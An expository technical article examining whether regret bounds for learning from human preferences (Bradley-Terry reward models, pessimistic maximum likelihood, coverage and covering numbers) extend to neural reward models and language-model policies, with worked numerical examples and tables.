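# Do regret guarantees for learning from human preferences hold for neural reward models and large language model policies?

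## Background: human comparisons, reward models and regret

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements about which of several answers is better. It turns those judgements into a numerical score, then trains the model to write answers that score well. OpenAI used RLHF to build InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that labelers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

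Regret guarantees are theorems that bound how much worse the trained model can be than the best available one, assuming that people's choices reflect some underlying measure of quality. The clearest of these theorems apply when there is a small table of options or when the measure of quality has a very simple formula. Neither condition holds for a language model, so it is unclear what the theorems imply about it.

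### From one comparison to a trained policy

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give a real example from PRISM, a dataset of judgements by 1,500 people in 75 countries. The prompt asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another answers that as of its last update it is Cyril Ramaphosa, and suggests checking a recent source. The person preferred the Ramaphosa answer. Preference data is a collection of such records, each with a prompt, two or more responses and a choice. The record doesn't include the reason for the choice. The preferred answer is more up to date, but also longer and more cautious, and the data would look the same whichever of these qualities led to the choice.

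Learning from many such records takes an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used since 1952. It supposes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has an unknown score $r^*(x,y)$, the true reward, and that

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If the true reward of the Ramaphosa answer is 1 higher than that of the other answer, the chance that a person prefers it is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 73%. The choices of the other 27 people in every 100 count as noise under this model, even if their reason is that they like short answers. A reward gap of 0 gives 50% and a gap of 3 gives about 95%.

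A reward model is a function that gives each prompt and response a score, with weights that developers fit to preference data. In InstructGPT it was itself a language model, with 6 billion weights and an output layer that produces a single number. The fitting method is maximum likelihood, which means choosing the weights that make the recorded choices most probable:

$$\hat r = \arg\max_r \sum_i \log \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_i^{\text{preferred}}) - r(x_i,y_i^{\text{rejected}})\big).$$

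For a single pair of responses, this is easy to do by hand. If ten people compare the two answers and seven choose Ramaphosa, the best-fitting gap is $\log(7/3) \approx 0.85$, which gives Ramaphosa a predicted 70% chance of being chosen. If all ten choose Ramaphosa, the likelihood keeps rising as the gap grows, so no finite gap fits best. That is one reason to cap the size of rewards, as many of the theorems do.

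Comparisons identify only differences in reward. Adding 5 to both answers' scores, or any other amount that depends only on the prompt, leaves every predicted probability unchanged. So the data can't distinguish a pair of good answers from a pair of bad ones. Ouyang and colleagues set this free constant by shifting the scores so that answers written by their labelers averaged zero. The constant doesn't affect regret, because regret compares two policies on the same prompts and the constant cancels.

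The last step trains the policy, a rule that gives each prompt a probability distribution over responses. Here the policy is the language model. Training starts from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the model as it stood before preference training, which usually also wrote the responses that people compared. The policy $\pi$ should then maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

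The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they differ more, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence. Theorists call the penalty KL regularisation. Ouyang and colleagues added it to limit overoptimisation, in which the true reward falls while the learned reward keeps rising.

The maximum has an exact formula: $\pi(y\mid x)$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta}$. Suppose the reference policy gives the Ramaphosa answer 20% of the time and the Zuma answer 80% of the time, and the learned reward is higher by 1 for the Ramaphosa answer. With $\beta = 1$, the odds of the Ramaphosa answer grow by a factor of $e$, and its share rises to 40%. With $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is $e^{10}$, about 22,000, and the share is 99.98%. Evaluating the formula directly is infeasible for a real language model because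 it requires a sum over every possible response, so developers approach the maximum by gradient steps, often with proximal policy optimisation (PPO).

### The response as a single action

A language model writes one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time, so each token could count as a separate decision. Theorists mostly treat the whole response as one decision. Ouyang and colleagues set up their training that way too, with one prompt, one response and one score per episode. This is reasonable, since people judge the finished answer and nothing in the outside world changes between tokens.

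Such a one-step problem is called a contextual bandit. The learner sees a context (the prompt), chooses an action (the response) and gets feedback on that action only. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) start from this setting in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* and then extend their results to problems with several steps. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) adds the KL penalty to it. Learning from comparisons doesn't quite fit the bandit definition, because a comparison gives feedback on two actions at once, without a score for either.

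The simplification makes the number of actions very large. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $10^{470}$ responses of 100 tokens. In *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) analyse a standard algorithm for bandits with $A$ unrelated actions. It begins by trying every action once, and the upper bound on its loss over $T$ rounds grows like $\sqrt{AT}$, up to logarithmic factors. This bound is useful for ten actions but not for $10^{470}$. Any useful theorem about language models therefore has to assume that responses resemble each other in some way a learner can exploit.

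### Two kinds of regret

Regret is the true reward lost relative to a comparison policy $\pi^*$, often the best one possible. Write $J(\pi)$ for the average true reward of a policy over prompts and responses. For one trained policy $\hat\pi$ the regret is

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi).$$

Suppose the true gap is 1, $\pi^*$ always gives the Ramaphosa answer, and $\hat\pi$ gives the Zuma answer one time in ten. The regret on that prompt is then 0.1. A developer who will release a single model and wants to know how good it is should look at this quantity.

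Other theorems bound a sum over $T$ rounds of learning, where the learner uses policy $\pi_t$ in round $t$:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_t)\big).$$

The sum measures how much performance was lost during learning. It matters when people are affected by the intermediate policies, for instance if a company keeps updating an assistant while customers use it.

Chen and colleagues use a bound on total regret to bound the expected regret of a single policy. If one of the policies is picked at random, its expected regret is the total divided by the number of rounds. A total of 200 over 10,000 rounds gives an average of 0.02, and by Markov's inequality the chosen policy's regret is at most 0.2 with probability at least 90%. Developers instead release the last policy or the one that tests best, and this argument doesn't cover that choice. A good final policy also doesn't imply low total regret,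 since a procedure could use terrible policies for 9,999 rounds and still finish with an excellent one.

Regret also depends on what $J$ includes. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) subtracts the KL penalty from the reward of both policies, so zero regret means matching the best *penalised* policy. In the example with $\beta = 1$, that policy gives the Ramaphosa answer only 40% of the time. Its penalised regret is zero, but it gets about 0.6 less true reward than a policy that always gives the better answer. Low penalised regret is therefore weak evidence of quality when the penalty is strong.

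### What the comparisons contain, and what the model can express

In offline learning, the preference data are complete before training begins. For example, people might compare the Zuma and Ramaphosa answers a thousand times before training and make no comparisons afterwards. In online learning, the current policy generates new pairs of answers, people compare them, and developers refit the reward model. If the policy drifts towards "Cyril Ramaphosa, whom every South African voted for", people get the chance to reject that answer in favour of the plain one only if learning is online.

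Actual projects often fall in between. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application to text, included a variant that kept collecting samples and periodically retrained the reward model. Most of the InstructGPT comparisons used outputs from models not yet trained on preferences, but some used outputs from policies that had been.

How far offline data can take a learner depends on coverage, meaning how often the data show the responses that a target policy would give. The coverage coefficient puts a number on it:

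$$C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

If a target policy always gives the Ramaphosa answer, the coefficient is 2 when the reference policy gives the two answers equally often, and 100 when the reference policy gives the Ramaphosa answer 1% of the time. Among a thousand pairs drawn from the reference policy, about 500 compare the two different answers in the first case and about 20 do in the second. The remaining pairs compare an answer with itself. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) cites limited coverage as the reason to collect data online.

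Realisability is the assumption that the model class contains the true reward (or, in some theorems, the best policy). Suppose a reward model can use only the number of words in a response, and the two responses are "Jacob Zuma" and "Cyril Ramaphosa". Both have two words, so they get the same score whatever the model's weights are, and the model predicts that people prefer each one 50% of the time. If people actually prefer one of them 73% of the time, more comparisons won't correct the prediction, even with perfect coverage.

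Zhu and colleagues assume a strong form of realisability, in which the true reward is a weighted sum of known, fixed features. The features they have in mind are the numbers that a language model computes just before its final layer. Liu and colleagues list 4,096 of them for LLaMA 7B, a model with 7 billion weights. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that InstructGPT's training could change these features too, but they hold them fixed to keep the analysis simple. Realisability is easier to believe for a large network that trains its own features, because it can express far more than a word count, but training may still not find the right function.

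### Accuracy on which responses?

Developers usually check a reward model on comparisons it has not seen. Ouyang and colleagues split their labelers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. The reward models predicted the choices of the new labelers 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for the labelers they had trained on. Disagreement between labelers limits how high these figures can go. Two training labelers agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time. If all labelers chose independently with the same probabilities, even the true reward would predict at most about 84% of their choices.

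Still, the test used new people but the same kind of responses, and training changes the responses. Liu and colleagues point out that accurate predictions on the original distribution don't guarantee accurate predictions on the distribution the trained policy produces, because training pushes the policy towards whatever the reward model scores highly, including responses it scores highly by mistake.

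The reward error, meaning the mean squared difference between learned and true reward, can be small on the reference policy's responses but large on the trained policy's. Suppose the reference policy produces some odd response once in a thousand times. That response's true reward is 1 below that of every other response, but the reward model puts it 4 above and makes no other mistake. The reward error on the reference policy's responses is then $0.001 \times 5^2 = 0.025$, which most tests would miss. By the formula above, training a policy with $\beta = 0.5$ multiplies the odds of the odd response by $e^8$, raising its share from 0.1% to 75%. The reward error on the new policy's responses is nearly 19.

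Measurements on real systems also suggest that a reward model's test accuracy is a poor guide to the quality of the policy trained on it. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports benchmark accuracies from 55.5% to 68.5% for eight strong reward models. The policies trained on them with PPO all scored between 59.5 and 60.7, and the least accurate reward model produced the best policy. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) calls this mismatch a "proxy gap".

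The source of the compared responses also seems to matter. In one experiment in *Chasing the Tail* (2025), training the reward model on the policy's own responses led to a win rate of 26.8%, compared with 22.4% when the responses came from a much stronger model. Mixing both sources gave 30.7% but brought no gain on a separate medical benchmark. The same AI model supplied the preferences and judged the results, so the win rates are evidence about matching that judge more than about pleasing people.

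### What could carry over

A regret theorem for this setting typically bounds the loss by an expression that grows when coverage is poor or the class of reward models is complex, and shrinks as comparisons accumulate. At best, the bound would still be below the worst possible loss when calculated with the real values of these quantities. Otherwise the bound is vacuous, but the quantities in it might still matter in practice, with better coverage giving better policies. The algorithm analyzed in the theorem might also work where the proof doesn't apply. An example is pessimism, which scores a policy by the lowest value consistent with the data and so discounts responses that people have rarely judged.

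Chen and colleagues judge that existing guarantees beyond the tabular setting remain far from the deep networks in use. Their judgment applies mainly to the numerical value of the regret bound. Which of these carry over to large networks: the bound's value, the quantities that determine it, or the algorithm?

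## What is proved when the reward is linear in known features

Zhu and colleagues prove a theorem that gives a regret bound, the quantities that determine it and an algorithm that achieves it. Their proof builds on earlier work on a simpler problem, in which each response has its own score.

### A separate score for each response

In *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) consider a learner who sees $n$ noisy comparisons between $d$ items with unknown scores. Theorists call this the tabular case because the unknown scores form a table with one number per item.

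Suppose the items are three answers to the question about the South African president: Zuma, Ramaphosa and Mbeki. People compare Zuma with Ramaphosa in 99% of cases and Ramaphosa with Mbeki in the other 1%. If $e_Z$, $e_R$ and $e_M$ are the errors in the three estimated scores, Shah and colleagues measure the total error by

$$\|e\|^2 = 0.99\,(e_Z-e_R)^2 + 0.01\,(e_R-e_M)^2.$$

The total error $\|e\|^2$ counts the error in each gap in proportion to how often people compared that pair. Shah and colleagues prove that maximum likelihood brings $\|e\|^2$ down to the order of $d/n$, and that no other method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. But the total can be small even when the error on a rarely compared pair is large. If $\|e\|$ is 0.1, the gap between Zuma and Ramaphosa is off by at most about 0.1, while the gap between Ramaphosa and Mbeki could be off by 1. If nobody had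 compared Mbeki with anyone, the data would put no limit on that error.

The result also requires a cap on the scores, because the worst-case error is infinite without one. It gives no useful bound for a language model, because $d$ would be the number of possible responses.

### Replacing the table with features

Zhu and colleagues shrink $d$ by assuming that

$$r^*(x,y) = \theta^*\cdot\phi(x,y) = \sum_{j=1}^{d}\theta^*_j\,\phi_j(x,y).$$

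Here $\phi$ is a fixed, known function that turns a prompt and a response into $d$ numbers, the features. The learner only has to find the $d$ weights in $\theta^*$. The theorem assumes that every feature vector has length at most $L$ and the weight vector has length at most $B$, so every reward lies between $-LB$ and $LB$. It also requires the weights to sum to zero. In the tabular case, where each feature vector is 1 in the response's own coordinate and 0 elsewhere, this removes the free constant in the scores.

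When the reward is linear in known features, a comparison can be informative about responses that nobody has judged. Suppose one feature records whether an answer suggests checking a recent source. If people comparing answers about South Africa like that suggestion, the learner can give it the same weight in an answer about Brazil. This works only if people value the suggestion equally in both cases.

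Papers still commonly assume that the reward is linear in known features. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) makes this assumption with features from a fixed encoder, and the results on linear rewards in *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) require a known feature map.

### How close the fitted weights come

For comparison $i$, let $z_i$ be the features of one response minus the features of the other. The data enter the theorem through the matrix

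$$\Sigma_D = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n z_i z_i^\top, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad \|u\|_{\Sigma_D}=\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n (u\cdot z_i)^2}.$$

Let $u=\hat\theta-\theta^*$ be the error in the fitted weights. Then $u\cdot z_i$ is the error in the predicted reward gap for pair $i$, and the data-weighted norm of $u$ is the root-mean-square of these errors over the pairs that people compared. When each response has its own coordinate, this is the quantity that Shah and colleagues use.

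Lee and colleagues prove that, for numerical ratings, taking differences between responses to the same prompt cancels whatever affects them all equally, which removes a bias that arises when each rating is fitted separately. Taking differences can also increase the variance, depending on how the feature differences are spread.

The estimation bound of Zhu and colleagues is that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

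$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_{\Sigma_D+\lambda I} \le C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}+\lambda B^2}, \qquad \gamma=\frac{1}{2+e^{-LB}+e^{LB}}.$$

$C$ is an unspecified absolute constant. Adding $\lambda I$ to $\Sigma_D$, where $\lambda$ is a small number and $I$ is the identity matrix, keeps the matrix invertible when the compared responses never differ in some direction. If $\Sigma_D$ is already invertible, $\lambda$ can be zero, and the bound is then of order $\sqrt{(d+\log(1/\delta))/(\gamma^2 n)}$.

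The number $\gamma$ is the slope of the sigmoid at a reward gap of $LB$. It measures how much people's choices change when the gap changes. The slope is 0.25 at a gap of 0 and about 0.007 at a gap of 5. Raising the gap from 5 to 6 increases the chance of preferring the better answer only from 99.3% to 99.8%, so it takes many comparisons to distinguish a gap of 5 from a gap of 6.

In the proof, the negative log-likelihood has curvature of at least $\gamma$ around $\theta^*$, and the randomness in people's choices gives it a slope of about $\sqrt{d/n}$ at $\theta^*$. This slope can shift its minimum from $\theta^*$ by roughly the slope divided by the curvature, or $\sqrt{d/n}/\gamma$.

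The published formula for $\gamma$ is wrong. Rewards between $-LB$ and $LB$ can differ by as much as $2LB$, so the proof derives $\gamma = 1/(2+e^{-2LB}+e^{2LB})$. Only this smaller value is proved. The difference is large because $LB$ appears in an exponent.

Even the corrected $\gamma$ is a worst case, because it is computed as if every comparison had the largest gap allowed. If people mostly compare responses of similar quality, the fitted weights should be more accurate than the bound implies.

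### Pessimistic maximum likelihood

*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) shows how chance errors in the estimates for rarely tried options can mislead a learner that picks the option with the highest estimate.

Suppose one answer has a true reward of 0.5 and 10,000 noisy scores, while a hundred bad answers each have a true reward of 0 and one noisy score. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the good answer's average will be very close to 0.5, but the highest score among the bad answers will typically be about 2.5. A learner that picks the highest average will almost certainly pick a bad answer. If the learner first subtracts three standard errors from each average, the good answer drops to about 0.47 and the highest bad one to about $-0.5$.

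Zhu and colleagues apply this idea to comparisons. Write $f$ for the right-hand side of the estimation bound. The learner begins with a confidence set, which contains all weights that the data leave plausible:

$$\Theta = \{\theta : \|\theta-\hat\theta\|_{\Sigma_D+\lambda I}\le f\}.$$

This set is an ellipsoid around the fitted weights, cut off where weights would exceed the cap on their length. It is narrower in directions where the compared responses differed more. The true weights lie inside it with probability at least $1-\delta$.

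The learner then computes a worst-case value for every policy. Let $\bar\phi(\pi)$ be the average feature vector of the responses that policy $\pi$ gives, and let $v$ be some fixed reference vector, whose purpose will become clear below. The worst-case value is

$$\hat J(\pi)=\min_{\theta\in\Theta}\theta\cdot(\bar\phi(\pi)-v) = \hat\theta\cdot(\bar\phi(\pi)-v) - f\,\big\|(\Sigma_D+\lambda I)^{-1/2}(\bar\phi(\pi)-v)\big\|,$$

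if one ignores the cap when taking the minimum. So it equals the estimated value minus a penalty for uncertainty. Finally, the learner chooses the policy $\hat\pi$ with the highest $\hat J$.

To bound the regret, write $J'(\pi)$ for the true value minus $\theta^*\cdot v$. This shifts all policies equally, so

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi) = \big[J'(\pi^*)-\hat J(\pi^*)\big]+\big[\hat J(\pi^*)-\hat J(\hat\pi)\big]+\big[\hat J(\hat\pi)-J'(\hat\pi)\big].$$

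The middle bracket is at most zero because $\hat\pi$ maximises $\hat J$. The last bracket is at most zero because a worst case over a set containing the true weights can't exceed the truth. What remains is the amount by which the learner underestimates $\pi^*$, and this is at most twice the penalty on $\pi^*$:

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\le 2f\,\big\|(\Sigma_D+\lambda I)^{-1/2}(\bar\phi(\pi^*)-v)\big\|.$$

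The features of the trained policy don't appear in this bound. A learner without pessimism needs accurate estimates for every response whose reward it might overestimate, while a pessimistic learner only needs data that cover one good policy. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) describes this change as going from all-policy to single-policy coverage. The inequality also holds with any other policy in place of $\pi^*$, so it bounds the learner's regret against every policy that the data cover well.

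### Feature coverage

The last factor in the bound measures how far the comparison policy's average features lie from $v$, relative to how much the compared responses differed in that direction. It serves the same purpose as the coverage coefficient does elsewhere. The coverage coefficient is infinite for a policy that gives a response the reference policy never produces, but the feature-coverage factor can still be small if other comparisons varied the same features.

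The choice of $v$ can decide whether the factor is finite. Zhu and colleagues give an example with two responses whose features are $(1,1)$ and $(1,0)$. The responses differ only in the second feature, so comparing them gives no information about the weight on the first. With $v=0$, the factor for the first response grows without limit as $\lambda$ shrinks, but with $v=(1,0)$ it is at most 1. Changing $v$ doesn't change the problem, since the weight on the first feature can't affect which response is better. Their rule of thumb is to set $v$ to the most common feature vector in the data.

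If $\Sigma_D$ is invertible and $\lambda=0$, the root-mean-square length of the vectors $z_i$ in these units is exactly $\sqrt d$, because the average of $z_i^\top\Sigma_D^{-1}z_i$ is the trace of the identity matrix. With 4,096 features, the factor for the difference between two typical responses to a single prompt is therefore about 64. The factor for the average difference over many prompts can be much smaller, because differences in unrelated directions partly cancel.

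Zhu and colleagues also prove that every learning method has a regret of at least order $\Lambda\sqrt{d/n}$ on some problem whose coverage factor is at most $\Lambda$, provided that $d>6$, $\Lambda\ge2$ and $n$ is large enough. Their proof constructs problems with $d/3$ prompts and three responses to each. On every prompt, one response is either slightly better or slightly worse than the main alternative, and that response appears in only a fraction $2/\Lambda^2$ of the comparisons. No method can reliably tell which case holds on each prompt, so every method makes many wrong choices.

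This lower bound matches the upper bound in $d$, $n$ and $\Lambda$, but it doesn't contain the factor $1/\gamma$, so it doesn't show that regret must grow exponentially with the range of rewards. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) tries to avoid that growth by collecting comparisons online.

The optimality also depends on how coverage is measured. *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓ_p Confidence Sets* (Li, Ma and Srebro, 2022) compares confidence sets of different shapes for learning from numerical rewards. The ellipsoid is optimal if one caps the Euclidean length of the rescaled feature vector, as Zhu and colleagues do. A box-shaped set's guarantee is never worse, up to logarithmic factors, and is better by a factor of $\sqrt d$ when the rescaled vector points along a single coordinate. With 4,096 features this could be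 a 64-fold improvement, but only if the good policy differs from the reference in such a simple way.

### Four actions on which the plain estimate fails

Zhu and colleagues construct a small example to show that pessimism can be necessary. It has one prompt, four actions and the true weights $\theta^*=(-1,\,0.1,\,0.9)$. The third feature is zero for every action, so its weight only makes the weights sum to zero.

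People compare actions 1 and 2 in $n-1$ of the $n$ comparisons, and actions 2 and 3 just once. Nobody ever compares action 4, which is the best. Action 2 is worse than action 3 by 1, but under the Bradley-Terry model it still wins their only comparison with probability 27%. Suppose that happens, with $n=1{,}000$, and action 1 wins 525 of its 999 comparisons with action 2. Maximum likelihood then makes the first weight about as large as the cap allows:

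| Action | Features | True reward | Estimated reward | Coverage factor ($v=0$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | 1.46 | 31.6 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 | 1.36 | 31.6 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.10 | 1.0 |

A learner who trusts the estimates picks action 1 and loses 1.0. The other 999 comparisons don't help because actions 1 and 2 share the first feature, which cancels from their difference.

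The theorem shows that the expected loss is at least 0.1 for every $n$ above 1. One counting step in the proof is valid only for $n$ above 500, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it. If the estimated first weight is positive, action 1 scores above action 4 and action 2 scores above action 3, whatever the second weight is. The single lucky win makes the first weight positive except in a few unlikely cases with small $n$, and the expected loss is at least about 0.26.

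Pessimism avoids the mistake by subtracting $f$ times the coverage factor. With $f=0.05$, actions 1 and 2 drop to about $-0.12$ and $-0.22$, action 3 stays at 0 and action 4 gets 0.05. The learner picks action 4, which nobody has judged, because its feature vector $(0,1,0)$ equals the difference between those of actions 1 and 2, which people have compared 999 times.

The radius in the theorem is much larger than 0.05. If we set $C=1$, use the published $\gamma$ and drop the $\log(1/\delta)$ term, $f$ is about 1 for $n=1{,}000$. The penalty on action 4 then outweighs its small advantage, so the learner picks action 3 and loses 0.1. The learner would need more than 100,000 comparisons to choose action 4. So the theorem's version of pessimism prevents the large loss immediately but is very slow to find the best action, even with three features.

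"For every $n$" could also mislead, because only one comparison involves action 3 and its share of the data shrinks as $n$ grows. If people compared actions 2 and 3 in a fixed 1% of cases, the plain estimate would converge to the correct first weight and its loss would go to zero. The example is evidence that a larger dataset doesn't help if the new comparisons leave the same gap, but not that plain maximum likelihood fails on most datasets.

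Zhu and colleagues also simulated this problem with 10 to 500 comparisons, repeating each sample size 100 times. As comparisons accumulated, the error in the data-weighted norm shrank and the pessimistic policy's regret fell towards zero, but the policy from the plain estimate stayed poor. They consider overoptimisation of real reward models the same failure, though they ran no experiments on language models.

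### Rankings of several responses

The labelers for InstructGPT ranked several responses at a time, and its developers split each ranking into pairs. A ranking of nine responses gives 36 pairs. These pairs aren't independent, but Zhu and colleagues prove that treating them as separate comparisons still leads to regret bounds of the same form. In these bounds, $n$ counts rankings, so a ranking of nine responses adds 1 to $n$, not 36.

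They also analyse an estimator that uses the probability of the whole ranking. It makes better use of very large datasets and had the smaller error in their simulations with rankings of four and nine responses. Its finite-sample bound looks worse by a factor of $K^2$ for rankings of $K$ responses, which they attribute to a loose analysis.

### The bound for a language model's final layer

The theorem applies most directly to a reward model that keeps a language model's features fixed and trains only a final linear layer. For LLaMA 7B, $d$ is 4,096. If we set the absolute constants and the coverage factor to 1 and drop the $\log(1/\delta)$ term, the regret bound with 100,000 comparisons is $\sqrt{4096/100{,}000}/\gamma$, or about $0.2/\gamma$.

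| Cap on rewards, $LB$ | Largest possible loss, $2LB$ | Bound with the published $\gamma$ | Bound with the $\gamma$ from the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.03 | 1.93 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 1.36 | 4.48 |
| 5 | 10 | 30 | 4,460 |

With $LB=1$ and the published $\gamma$, the bound rules out only the worse half of the possible losses. Lowering the bound to 0.1 would take about 10.6 million comparisons, or 37 million with the $\gamma$ from the proof. With $LB=5$, the bound is vacuous for both values of $\gamma$.

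A cap of 1 is also restrictive because it implies that people never prefer one answer to another more than 88% of the time. If people prefer some answer 95% of the time, the reward gap is about 3 and $LB$ must be at least 1.5, where the bound with a valid proof is already vacuous.

Some of this looseness comes from using the full number of features. The proof replaces a trace with its upper limit $d$, but the trace is smaller if the feature differences mostly lie in a few directions. Zhu and colleagues make a similar point when they write that the features of meaningful text usually lie on a low-dimensional surface. If about 100 directions mattered, the 1.03 would fall to about 0.16, plus a contribution from $\lambda$. But a coverage factor of 1 is optimistic, and nobody has worked out the constant $C$.

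### The limits that the proof leaves

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm may not be directly implementable for a neural network. With a fixed feature map, the penalty requires a matrix with $4{,}096^2$ entries, about 17 million, which is easy to handle. The analogous matrix for all 7 billion weights would have about $5\times10^{19}$ entries. Finding the best policy is hard even with fixed features, because the penalty depends on the policy's average features over all prompts, so the learner can't choose the best response to each prompt separately.

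Researchers have proposed several substitutes:

- *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) estimates uncertainty from the reward model's final-layer features alone, which is close to the linear theory.
- *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes methods that train several reward models and take their lowest score, or their average minus a multiple of their variance.
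- *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) applies pessimism to a given list of candidate responses, which avoids the search over policies. Its confidence bounds are valid only in the limit of large datasets.
- Value-incentivised preference optimisation (VPO) needs no explicit estimate of uncertainty. When fitting the reward model, it penalises rewards under which some policy would do very well. According to *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025), its regret shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ if the reward is linear and the data have sufficient coverage.

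Zhu and colleagues suggest that KL regularisation, which developers already use, serves a similar purpose to their algorithm because it keeps the policy near the data, but the two aren't equivalent. Suppose the reference policy in the four-action example generates the compared actions. It never produces action 4, so a policy with a KL or chi-squared penalty can't choose it at any penalty strength. Pessimism over features finds action 4 because it penalises unfamiliar features, and action 4 has a new combination of familiar ones.

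The other limit is that the feature map is fixed. Zhu and colleagues leave open how to build a valid confidence set when training changes the features. In an appendix, they prove an estimation bound for smooth nonlinear rewards, but it includes a term that grows with the curvature of the reward function and doesn't shrink with more comparisons, so the bound would stay above zero even with unlimited data.

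## The view that the guarantees extend to neural reward models

The pessimism argument of Zhu and colleagues works for any confidence set that contains the true reward, including a set of neural networks, so the reward doesn't have to be linear. Linearity matters in an earlier step, which bounds the distance between the fitted reward and the true one. In that step, linearity limits how many different reward functions the learner has to tell apart, and $d$ measures that number. To get guarantees for neural networks, theorists therefore replace $d$ with a complexity measure that also applies to networks.

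### Counting reward functions instead of features

Suppose the learner chooses from a list of $M$ reward functions. Let $l(r)$ be the expected log-likelihood of one comparison under the function $r$, and $\hat l(r)$ the average over $N$ recorded comparisons. If log-likelihoods are never larger than $\kappa_0$ in size, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$|\hat l(r)-l(r)|\le\kappa_0\sqrt{\frac{\log(2M/\delta)}{2N}}\quad\text{for all } M \text{ functions at once.}$$

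With 10,000 comparisons and $\delta=0.05$, the right-hand side is about $0.030\,\kappa_0$ for a million functions and $0.040\,\kappa_0$ for a trillion. A much longer list increases it only a little because it depends on the logarithm of the list's length.

A neural network with adjustable weights can express infinitely many functions, but many of them are nearly identical. The covering number of a class is the smallest number of functions such that every member of the class is within distance $\tau$ of one of them. The proof applies the inequality to these functions and adds a small term to account for the distance.

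For a linear reward, the logarithm of the covering number is roughly proportional to the number of weights, $d$. If every weight lies between $-1$ and $1$, ten values are enough to approximate each one to within 0.1. That gives $10^d$ combinations, whose natural logarithm is about $2.3d$. The dimension in the linear theorem is therefore a special case of the logarithm of the covering number.

A network may also be unable to express the true reward. Write $\mathcal F$ for the class of functions the network can express and $\hat r$ for the one with the highest likelihood on the data. Then

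$$l(r^*)-l(\hat r)\;\le\; 2\sup_{r\in\mathcal F}|l(r)-\hat l(r)|\;+\;\inf_{r\in\mathcal F}\,[\,l(r^*)-l(r)\,].$$

The supremum is the sampling error, which shrinks with more comparisons and grows with the covering number. The infimum is the approximation error, which more comparisons can't reduce. For example, a reward model whose only input is the number of words has a tiny sampling error but a large approximation error. A larger network reduces the approximation error and increases the sampling error. Unlike the linear theorem, this division of the error doesn't require realisability.

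### Smooth rewards and deep networks

Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025) turn this into a regret bound in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*. They represent each prompt as $d$ numbers between 0 and 1 and assume that the reward of each response varies smoothly with those numbers, with smoothness measured by the Hölder exponent $\beta$. With $\beta=1$, the reward changes by at most a constant times the distance between two prompts. With $\beta=2$, roughly the same limit applies to the reward's slope.

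For a learner who always picks the response with the highest fitted reward, the regret is of order

$$\left\{d^{\beta}N^{-\beta/(d+2\beta)}+\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{N}}\right\}^{1/(3-2\alpha)}.$$

The expression in braces bounds the squared error of the fitted reward. The exponent outside the braces converts this into a bound on regret and depends on $\alpha$, a number between 0 and 1 that is higher when people's preferences are clearer. Luo and colleagues choose the size of the network so that sampling error and approximation error shrink at the same rate.

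This example assumes a million comparisons and $\beta=2$, and omits the factor $d^\beta$ and the $\delta$ term. The cube root applies when one assumes nothing about how clear the preferences are.

| Dimension $d$ | $N^{-\beta/(d+2\beta)}$ | After the cube root | Growth in $N$ needed to halve the second column |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.52 | 128-fold |
| 20 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 4,096-fold |
| 100 | 0.77 | 0.92 | $4.5\times10^{15}$-fold |
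| 4,096 | 0.99 | 1.00 | $10^{617}$-fold |

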